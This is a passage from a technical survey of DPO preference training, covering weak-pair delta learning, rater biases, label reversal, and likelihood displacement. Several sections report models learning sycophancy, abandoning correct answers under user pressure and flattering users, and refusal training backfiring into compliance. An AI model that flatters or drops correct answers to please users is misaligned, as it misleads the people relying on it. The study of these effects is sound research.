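If the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected one in 30%, a guess at which response is preferred, based only on bullet points, is right 75% of the time. Adding more prompts does not help, because every new pair has the same bias. On GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier given only formatting marks could separate preferred from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another.

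Curci and colleagues did not remove these traits and train again, so they have not shown that the traits caused the failure. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, gave better averages than single pairs for three of the four students they tested. This supports their account, but the results stayed well below those with judged data. Another possible explanation is that some of their pairs combined two models far stronger than the student, much like the harmful 72B pairs. Geng and colleagues had also raised a larger OLMo model from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of Qwen models, so the method does not always fail outside Tülu. Whichever explanation is right, the formula is not limited to formatting, since a factual mistake that the larger model makes more often than the smaller one also predicts the label.

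In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training Qwen3-8B on pairs from two models that had been trained to use search, a 7B and a 3B, also lowered its score by 1.3 points on a test of questions that require several facts.

### Evidence that the preferred response matters most

Before delta learning, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, they argued that a poor preferred response does more harm than a good rejected one. A model has many good ways to answer, so suppressing one leaves others. But probabilities sum to 1, so making a poor response more likely takes probability from better ones. Their method, fDPO, has the model write its own answer to each prompt before every pass through the data. If a reward model scores that answer above the preferred response, fDPO drops the pair. In their tests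 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, fDPO outperformed ordinary DPO. The same rule would probably have dropped much of the weak UltraFeedback data that Llama learned from.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan, Cai and colleagues, argues for good preferred responses using a larger model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Geng and colleagues also used. Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied either the preferred or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. Their main measure is AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is adjusted for length.

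| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the preferred response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so they ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the gap from that of the preferred response's quality. With a gap of about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, models trained on better preferred responses scored 33.0 and those trained on worse ones scored 24.3. With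 a gap of about 1.4, the scores were 28.4 and 21.3. When they kept the preferred responses identical and widened the gap by swapping the rejected ones, the score rose by only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

They also tried sampling the rejected responses from the model during training. They show that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the preferred responses, because pushing down a model's own samples has no effect on average. Tokens the model often writes are sampled more but receive small pushes, while rare tokens receive large ones, and these effects balance out. In the experiment, the two methods scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2, with 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for SFT. In this setting, an error in the preferred responses would have little to offset it, and the model would learn to imitate it.

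### What DPO would learn from unlimited data

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

Here π_w(y|x) is how often response y appears among the preferred responses to prompt x, and π_l(y|x) is how often it appears among the rejected ones. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result depends on these two frequencies only through their ratio. If a response is equally common on both sides, the ratio is 1, however bad the response is, and only the scaling changes its probability from the reference model's.

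The exponent turns small differences in frequency into large differences in weight. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is 1.5 times as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Suppose a question has only two answers, and the right one makes up 70% of the preferred responses and 80% of the rejected ones. Among 100 random pairs, the wrong answer is preferred to the right one in 24, and the reverse is true in 14. To match those odds with β at 0.1, DPO must multiply the model's odds of giving the wrong answer by (24/14)¹⁰, or about 220. A model that initially gave the wrong answer 25% of the time would end up giving it about 99% of the time.

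Real training doesn't fully meet the assumptions of this derivation. The derivation treats the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws. They aren't independent when a judge picks the better of two responses, because whether a middling response is preferred depends on the response it is compared with. The assumption fits better when the two responses come from separate models. The formula also requires enough data to estimate the ratio, but a long response usually occurs only once in a dataset. Its estimated ratio is then infinite or zero, and the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from one response to similar ones.

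Another of their theorems also has a problem with generalisation. It states that a training step does not change the probability of a response that is missing from the data, but the proof adjusts each response's log-probability separately, as if a model stored one number per response. Even for such a model, the claim is only approximately true. Suppose the preferred, rejected and absent responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Raising the preferred response's logit by 0.05 and lowering the rejected response's by 0.05 leaves the absent response's logit unchanged, but its probability drops to 0.392 because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

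A neural network departs from the claim much further, because its responses share parameters. In the bold-section experiment, the model learned to write 81 sections from data that contained only responses with two or three. If the theorem held exactly for networks, DPO could not improve answers to new prompts, yet every benchmark gain in both papers is on new prompts. The weaker claim that DPO does not directly raise the probability of an absent response still holds, so a good answer that never appears in the data can become more likely only through its resemblance to responses that do.

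### How far the two papers conflict

The student in the Tülu experiment scored almost six points higher than the 3B model that wrote its preferred responses. The quality of the preferred responses is therefore not a strict ceiling on what the model can learn, although Pan and colleagues describe it as a ceiling. Much of the remaining disagreement between the two groups comes from differences in what they measured.

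Both groups started from the same model and found that training on weak pairs helped. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, even the low-over-worst pairs doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score. The quality of the preferred response had a large effect mainly on that benchmark, where moving from low to best preferred responses added 10.7 points, compared with 1.1 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues average eleven benchmarks, which dilutes the effect of any one of them. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, their results also show a steep effect, with students scoring 15.8 when the preferred responses came from the 1.5B model and 36.1 when they came from the 3B model. Pan and colleagues also sorted responses with a reward model, and AlpacaEval's judge may score some of the same qualities highly.

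The gaps are hard to compare because one group used GPT-4o's five-point scale and the other used a reward model whose scores have no fixed range. If even the small gaps in the second study are above the point where gains level off, widening them should do little, as Pan and colleagues found.

Geng and colleagues saw quickly diminishing returns from making preferred responses better than the student's own, while Pan and colleagues saw scores rise all the way to the best of their five tiers. The two results are compatible if the student's own answers would rank near the top of those tiers, but not if they would rank near the bottom. The training also differed. Geng and colleagues had up to 264,806 pairs, tuned the settings for each dataset and divided each response's log-probability by its length, while Pan and colleagues used fewer prompts and one fixed configuration. More data and tuning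 may have made up for weaker responses.

### An error on both sides and an error on one

Both lines of work suggest that DPO does little direct harm when an error is equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and in the theorem the error disappears from the difference between the teachers. The closest experimental support is the bold-section control with three sections on each side. An earlier round of SFT on the preferred responses would still have taught the model the error.

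In the matched-gap experiment, making both responses worse by about two points lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points. This seems to conflict with the claim that shared errors cancel, but responses with equally low scores can contain different errors. If one response gives the wrong date for a treaty and the other names the wrong country, they may score alike, but their errors don't cancel. Weaker pairs also contain less worth learning, so the model can improve less even if it learns no errors.

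A model can learn an error that is more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. Reversing the bold-section labels took the model from 5.9 sections to 1.1. Jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, provide a less artificial example. Qwen 3B resists them less well than Qwen 1.5B, averaging 57.6 against 71.1 on three tests. After Tülu-3-8B-SFT learned to prefer the 3B model's responses, its score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because the 3B model's responses were worse on this trait, though better on most others. That can explain only part of the fall, because the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, and pairs from two Llama models lowered it to 82.0 even though the preferred Llama model was the more resistant one. The prompts that all these datasets share probably account for much of the fall.

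In one pair printed by Geng and colleagues, the prompt asks when humans first settled. The preferred response gives dates for several continents, but it places the first European settlement in the Levant, which is in Asia. The rejected response is vaguer and has other faults, but it doesn't mention the Levant. DPO rewards the preferred response's error along with its useful detail, as it does with the wrong year in the Canberra pair. An average quality gap doesn't show whether the smaller model makes such errors often enough for other pairs to offset this effect.

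## Flaws that raters reward

The misplaced settlement in the Levant pair may be a random error of a type that is just as common in rejected responses. It may also be an example of a type of error that is more common in preferred responses across the dataset. The difference matters more as the number of pairs grows.

### Why accidents cancel and shared faults add up

If a trait appears in only one response of each pair and doesn't affect raters' choices, chance typically gives one side about 10 more wins than the other in 100 pairs. If raters choose the response with the trait 55% of the time, the expected difference is also 10. With 10,000 pairs, the difference from chance grows to about 100, but the expected difference from the 55% preference grows to 1,000. More data therefore makes a consistent preference easier to distinguish from chance and easier to learn.

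A particular wrong date may occur only once, so no other example cancels it directly. But anything it shares with other errors, such as a habit of stating dates the model is unsure of, can cancel out.

If raters prefer the more flattering answer in 55% of pairs, DPO fits that preference just as it would fit a preference for accuracy. By the ratio formula, with β at 0.1 and pairs that are otherwise equal, a model that flattered in half its answers before training would flatter in 88% of them afterward.

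Disagreement between raters offers some protection. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that only the bias raters share can affect the policy, because the policy isn't conditioned on who judged each pair. But agreement doesn't show that the labels are sound. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, and quality checks based on agreement then miss the error.

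### What wins comparisons

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters share a bias toward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

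For each of seven datasets, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, so they did not have to choose the features in advance. Then they estimated how much each feature changed the win rate with length held constant. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, while on Reddit a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8, so such data can reward confidence whether or not the answer is right.

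Average lengths can hide a preference for longer responses. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But in MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements that Ferrara and colleagues use, a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival wins about 73% of the time. Preferred responses can also be longer when no rater chose them. When Curci and colleagues always labelled Qwen3-4B's responses as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs.

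All these figures are correlations. They show what a model could learn from the labels, but not whether it does.

### From the labels to the model's writing

Ferrara and colleagues measured both. In one experiment they planted the fault themselves, by ending every response in a dataset with a signature and simulating 60 raters who favoured women's names. The average preference was about 1.0 in log-odds, so when two responses were otherwise equal, a rater chose the one signed with a woman's name about 73% of the time. Before DPO, the model signed with men's and women's names equally often. In a second experiment they used MultiPref's real raters and looked at length and Markdown, the marks that produce headings, lists and bold text. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

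| Trait | Raters' tilt (log-odds) | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name (planted) | about 1.0 | 50% | 96% |
| Greater length | 0.99 | 289 tokens | 385 tokens |
| Markdown | 0.98 | 58% | 62% |

The first row is causal evidence because only the simulated raters' bias gave women's names an advantage. A second planted trait, names associated with Black Americans, rose from 52% to 99% even though a third of the raters had the opposite bias.

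Markdown use rose by no more than the variation between training runs, although raters favoured it as strongly as they favoured longer responses. DPO taught the model to rank formatted responses higher, but this barely changed what it wrote. The frequency of a fault in the labels therefore poorly predicts how much more often the model will produce it.

One possible reason comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They derive how a trait spreads when training optimises a learned reward. If the optimisation is weak, then for each prompt

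change in the trait's share ≈ strength × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that already have the trait, and the reward gap is how much higher those answers score on average than the others. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.02 when p is 2% or 98%. If a model almost always formats its answers to some prompts and almost never formats its answers to others, training has little variation to act on within each prompt, even if the overall rate is 58%. Ferrara and colleagues' results do not establish whether this is why Markdown use barely changed.

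Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several new answers. With more answers to choose from, it selected sycophantic ones more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. They did not retrain any model, so the test shows the effect of selecting by reward, which training approximates.

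### One dataset with its labels reversed

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by changing the labels in Olmo 3's preference data and leaving the text alone. About half of that data is 125,000 weak-pair comparisons of the kind Geng and colleagues proposed, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one.

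One study tested whether models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The study used 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
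|---|---|
| SFT only | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on the Qwen pairs | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the Qwen pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same prompts and responses, so the direction of the labels caused the difference. The effect probably comes from the two models that wrote the responses, since Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues then trained on responses from 15 pairs of models. Across these pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because models that give in more often also tend to be larger and more capable.

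The fault is almost impossible to find by reading the data. Only 4% of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. In those, both responses comply with a reasonable request. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an automated method had linked to sycophancy had little effect. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which means that much of the effect comes from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. Masking false sentences could not remove a fault like this, because it isn't in any individual sentence.

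Reversing the labels is a good experiment but a poor remedy, because it also trains the model to prefer responses that are worse in every other respect. A rate of 0.6% could come from a model that stands by correct answers or from one that ignores all objections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) addresses the risk of ignoring objections by building two sets of preference pairs, one for resisting pressure and one for revising an answer when there is reason to.

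Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on successive checkpoints of three open models. After SFT, the models already reached at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. In all three models' preference data, the preferred responses produced more of the internal activity associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones did, but preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

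Yang and colleagues tested models on mathematical and medical questions, with objections that escalated to justifications and citations. Olmo 3 7B gave up correct answers 60.5% of the time after SFT and 63.8% after DPO, and even the base models gave in often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found this behaviour largely absent from base models and present in every later checkpoint. Both studies included Olmo 3 7B, and the differences between their tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Preference training is clearly not the only source of the behaviour. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and many of the SFT examples were written by other models that had already been through preference training.

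### Relabelling and counterfactual pairs

A developer who knows which fault the labels reward can correct those labels and leave the rest unchanged. Movva and colleagues found Chatbot Arena pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied. Raters usually chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the researchers flipped the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples, the model picked the safe response in 46.2% of cases, and its other scores did not change significantly. The new labels caused the improvement, since nothing else differed.

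*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses reward models to relabel preference data, then trains policies on the new labels with DPO. In its examples, training on labels from an ordinary reward model made answers longer and added bold text and paragraphs. With labels from a corrected reward model, one policy's answer gained one paragraph and the other's gained none. These are individual answers, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

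The alternative is to add pairs in which the rejected response is the one with the flaw. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied reward models' bias toward five faults in responses: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add one fault while changing as little else as possible, then compared the reward models' choices with people's. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

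To correct reward models' preference for a fault, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the fault and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. Only the rejected response then has the fault, so training discourages it. After training on 500 such pairs for each of length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time and the one with jargon about 23% of the time. Their preference for vague versions fell from about 61% to 38.5%. This is causal evidence that the training pairs affect what reward models prefer, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test the effect on a policy. The preferred response was also already better before the rewrite, so a model can rank many of the pairs correctly without learning anything about the fault. Pairing a response with its own rewritten version would avoid this.

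When the labels can't be changed, the loss can correct for their bias toward a trait. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, adds a learned number to β × margin when only the preferred response has the trait and subtracts it when only the rejected response does. Preferences that the trait helps to explain then have less effect on training. The method removed 89% of the shift towards women's names and about half of the increase in response length on MultiPref.

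Someone has to identify a fault before any of these remedies can work, and suppressing one fault can encourage another. Ferrara and colleagues also tried an existing length penalty at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the Markdown rate rose to 70%, above the 62% that ordinary DPO produced. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is named after this kind of shift.

### Preferences and mistakes

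Users may want some of these traits. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Training the models against this preference slightly increased their disagreement with people, although the change was within the margin of error. Longer answers are sometimes better too. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which balancing the lengths in preference data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. Raters also differ in their tastes, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of those in one dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority.

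Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every rater favours a trait equally, the votes are the same whether the trait makes responses better or all the raters overrate it. A study therefore needs evidence besides votes to tell a preference from a mistake. Research on sycophancy often lacks such evidence. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this research does not evaluate how people perceive the responses classed as sycophantic.

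Isolating a trait can help show whether raters favor the trait itself or something that comes with it. In ordinary training pairs where only one response used jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. In pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote to isolate jargon, people chose the jargon response only 20.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the prompts and raters differed, but it suggests that raters of the ordinary pairs chose responses with jargon for their other features. Raters may also reject a trait because of where it appears. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, responses that mentioned sustainability did 34 points worse, apparently because it was irrelevant to those prompts. Adding prompts where sustainability is relevant would test that explanation.

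Another kind of test changes who judges or what they know. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the misconception in it. Giving the same pairs of answers to independent raters would test this. For factual errors, a study could let raters choose, show them a reliable source, and let them choose again. If they switch, their first choice was a mistake. If they still prefer the response with the error, they probably value something else in it, and comparing it with a corrected copy would show whether they want the error itself.

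## When preferred responses become less likely

Preference training is meant to make preferred responses more likely, so a fault that raters reward should become more common. But DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement and define it over a whole dataset, as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training lowers the loss. Whether the errors in those responses also become less likely depends on why the responses lose probability and which of their tokens lose it.

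When the preferred response loses probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, for instance if they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Even benign displacement can leave an error in place. If "Canberra, founded in 1927" loses probability to "Canberra, established in 1927", the model still gives the wrong year.

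### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many examples or tokens, and on the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues found it in a setting designed to exclude these causes. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, in ten runs with different prompts. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

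| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | forms of "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |

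When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" in lower case. When they were close in meaning, much of it went to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", but "Yes" became more likely instead. The results were similar when Razin and colleagues skipped the SFT pass or replaced DPO with a related loss.

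### How a similar rejected response pulls the preferred one down

Summing the first-order rule over the preferred response's tokens shows that the response becomes less likely when g_w · g_l exceeds |g_w|², the squared length of g_w. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the change is proportional to 1 − 2 = −1.

Such gradients can arise from the way a model represents its vocabulary. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and it stores another list for each token, the token's unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit. Suppose a model gives "No" and "Yes" a probability of about one half each and "Never" almost none, and has the unembeddings in this table:

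| Token | Unembedding | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 |

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the hidden embedding is the token's unembedding minus the probability-weighted average unembedding. That average is about (0, 0) here, so the gradients for "No" and "Never" are the ones in the example above. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). Because the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" point in similar directions, this step away from "Never" also moves the hidden embedding away from "No" and towards "Yes". The last column gives the inner product of each unembedding with this step, leaving out the step size. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from an amount that is the same for every other token, a token gains more the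 better its unembedding aligns with the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one.

Training also changes the unembeddings, which always pushes up the preferred token's probability. This adds |h|² × (1 − p + q) to the change, where h is the hidden embedding and p and q are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. Whether the token becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is larger. Yuan and colleagues prove that a preferred one-token response becomes more likely, but they hold the hidden embedding fixed, which leaves only the effect of the unembeddings.

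Gradient entanglement also makes both responses more likely when g_w · g_l is larger than |g_l|² but smaller than |g_w|². DPO can therefore make an error more likely even when the error is in the rejected response. One remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose is to divide each gradient by its length before subtracting. To first order, the preferred response then cannot become less likely. In the example above, its change would be +0.11 instead of −1.

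In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured these inner products in real data. For a Llama 3-8B model after SFT, g_w · g_l was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. In those pairs, training against the rejected response also pushes down the preferred response's probability, though not always enough to outweigh the increase from training on the preferred response. They attribute this to pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and "Dan got coke out of the cooler". Preferred responses in the test set also became less likely on average, so the effect was not limited to the training pairs. To weaken it, they multiply the rejected response's term in the margin by a number below 1, but this also tends to reduce the margin.

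### Refusals that turned into compliance

To test whether the "No" and "Never" result extends beyond one-word answers, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties.

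After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates dropped by similar amounts on held-out requests. None of the labels ranked compliance above refusal, and the training had no other goal that might have competed with safety.

The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. These were two versions of the same answer, like "No" and "Never". When the preferred refusal became less likely, part of its lost probability went to answers that complied. The refusal rate still fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals. It also fell when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals, which is less surprising because both answers in those pairs complied.

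In most of these pairs, both responses were refusals, yet training made refusals much rarer. This limits what one can conclude from the ratio formula, which suggests that DPO has little effect on content equally common in preferred and rejected responses. An error that both responses share might likewise become rarer or more common, depending on how the model represents it.

### A score that predicts displacement

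To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The score has the same form as the condition for displacement, with embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. If H_w is (1, 0) and H_l is (2, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The underlying theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1.

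Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In all three models they tested, the preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits separating the responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the fall. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

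CHES misses some causes of displacement because it leaves out the unembeddings. Two one-token responses to a prompt start from the same hidden embedding, so H_w equals H_l and the score is 0. Preferring "No" over "Never" therefore gets the same score as preferring "Yes" over "No". Longer responses that differ only in their last token also score 0. The score also rises with the length of the rejected response, since hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products. For filtering, Razin and colleagues used a version that corrects for length.

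In the refusal experiment, DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The increase was larger than that from training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. These pairs also show most clearly what the model should learn, so clearer labels may explain part of the gain.

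### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues found it hard to describe in general which longer responses gain probability. Ren and Sutherland propose a "squeezing effect", in which training that lowers the probability of an unlikely output shifts most of the lost probability to the output that was already most likely.

The effect comes from the softmax. Pushing down one token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step for a vocabulary of four tokens, with each logit changing by exactly the gradient.

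| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already unlikely, also nearly halves the probabilities of B and C, although neither was labeled as rejected. Lowering the probability of A, the most likely token, raises all the others. Rejected responses written by people or other models are often unlikely under the policy, so they cause more squeezing than on-policy ones. The effect also strengthens as training makes the rejected response less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why preferred responses eventually lose probability when DPO continues for a long time.

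In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, none of the tracked responses, including variants of the preferred ones, became more likely during DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, where outputs that were already unlikely were suppressed most.

Squeezing does not account for all displacement. At the first position where two responses differ, the side effects on all other tokens cancel, as they did for the other cities in the Canberra pair. Direct squeezing therefore occurs later in the rejected response, where the two contexts differ, so it affects the preferred response only through shared parameters. Squeezing also predicts the wrong direction of change in the OLMo experiment. "No" started as the most likely token, with a probability of 0.85, so pushing down "Never" should have made "No" even more likely. Its probability fell instead, and the unembeddings explain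 why.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) nevertheless treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. It traces them to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where lowering a response's probability makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest. To counter this, it proposes a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

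Squeezing depends on how likely the model considers a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. If the model assigns a high probability to a wrong date, squeezing can raise that probability further. If another writer's preferred response contains a correct fact that the model considers unlikely, squeezing pushes down the probability of that fact, just as it would for an unlikely error.

### A response can fall while its error rises

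The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it can fall while some of its tokens become more likely. Suppose the preferred response has one flawed token with gradient (0.5, −1) and one sound token with gradient (0.5, 1). Together they give g_w = (1, 0), as before. If g_l is again (2, 1), the flawed token's log-probability rises by 0.5 and the sound token's falls by 1.5, so the response's log-probability falls by 1 even though its error becomes more likely.

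In practice, the falls are also uneven across tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO changed each token's log-probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most changes were smaller than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest fall within a response was typically about 10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

In two other models, Im and colleagues counted tokens that fell by more than 2 as outliers. These made up 4.9% of tokens in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.8% in OLMo-7B-SFT. Based on the averages they report, the outliers account for about 68% of the net fall in each model. The 68% figure overstates how unusual the outliers are, because the tokens that fall the most always account for a large share. If the changes followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the same fraction of tokens with the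 largest falls would still account for about 41%.

Many outliers have little to do with facts. The most common in Mistral were full stops, line breaks and the word "the", and line breaks made up nearly a fifth of OLMo's outliers. A full stop may become less likely because the model has become more likely to continue the sentence, which would usually be harmless. But 36% of OLMo's outliers were content words, and Mistral's largest category, labelled as word fragments, also includes whole words such as "technology". Numbers made up only 2% to 4% of outliers, but without knowing how common numbers were among all tokens, we cannot conclude that wrong numbers are safe from displacement.

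Im and colleagues argue that displacement occurs because DPO does not control the total probability of the two responses. Their method, N-DPO, divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (log((p_w + p_l) / (r_w + r_l)))²

Here p_w and p_l are the length-adjusted probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the policy, r_w and r_l are the same quantities under the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4. If the policy gives them 0.45 and 0.25, the total stays at 0.7 and there is no penalty. If both fall, to 0.25 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.2 × λ.

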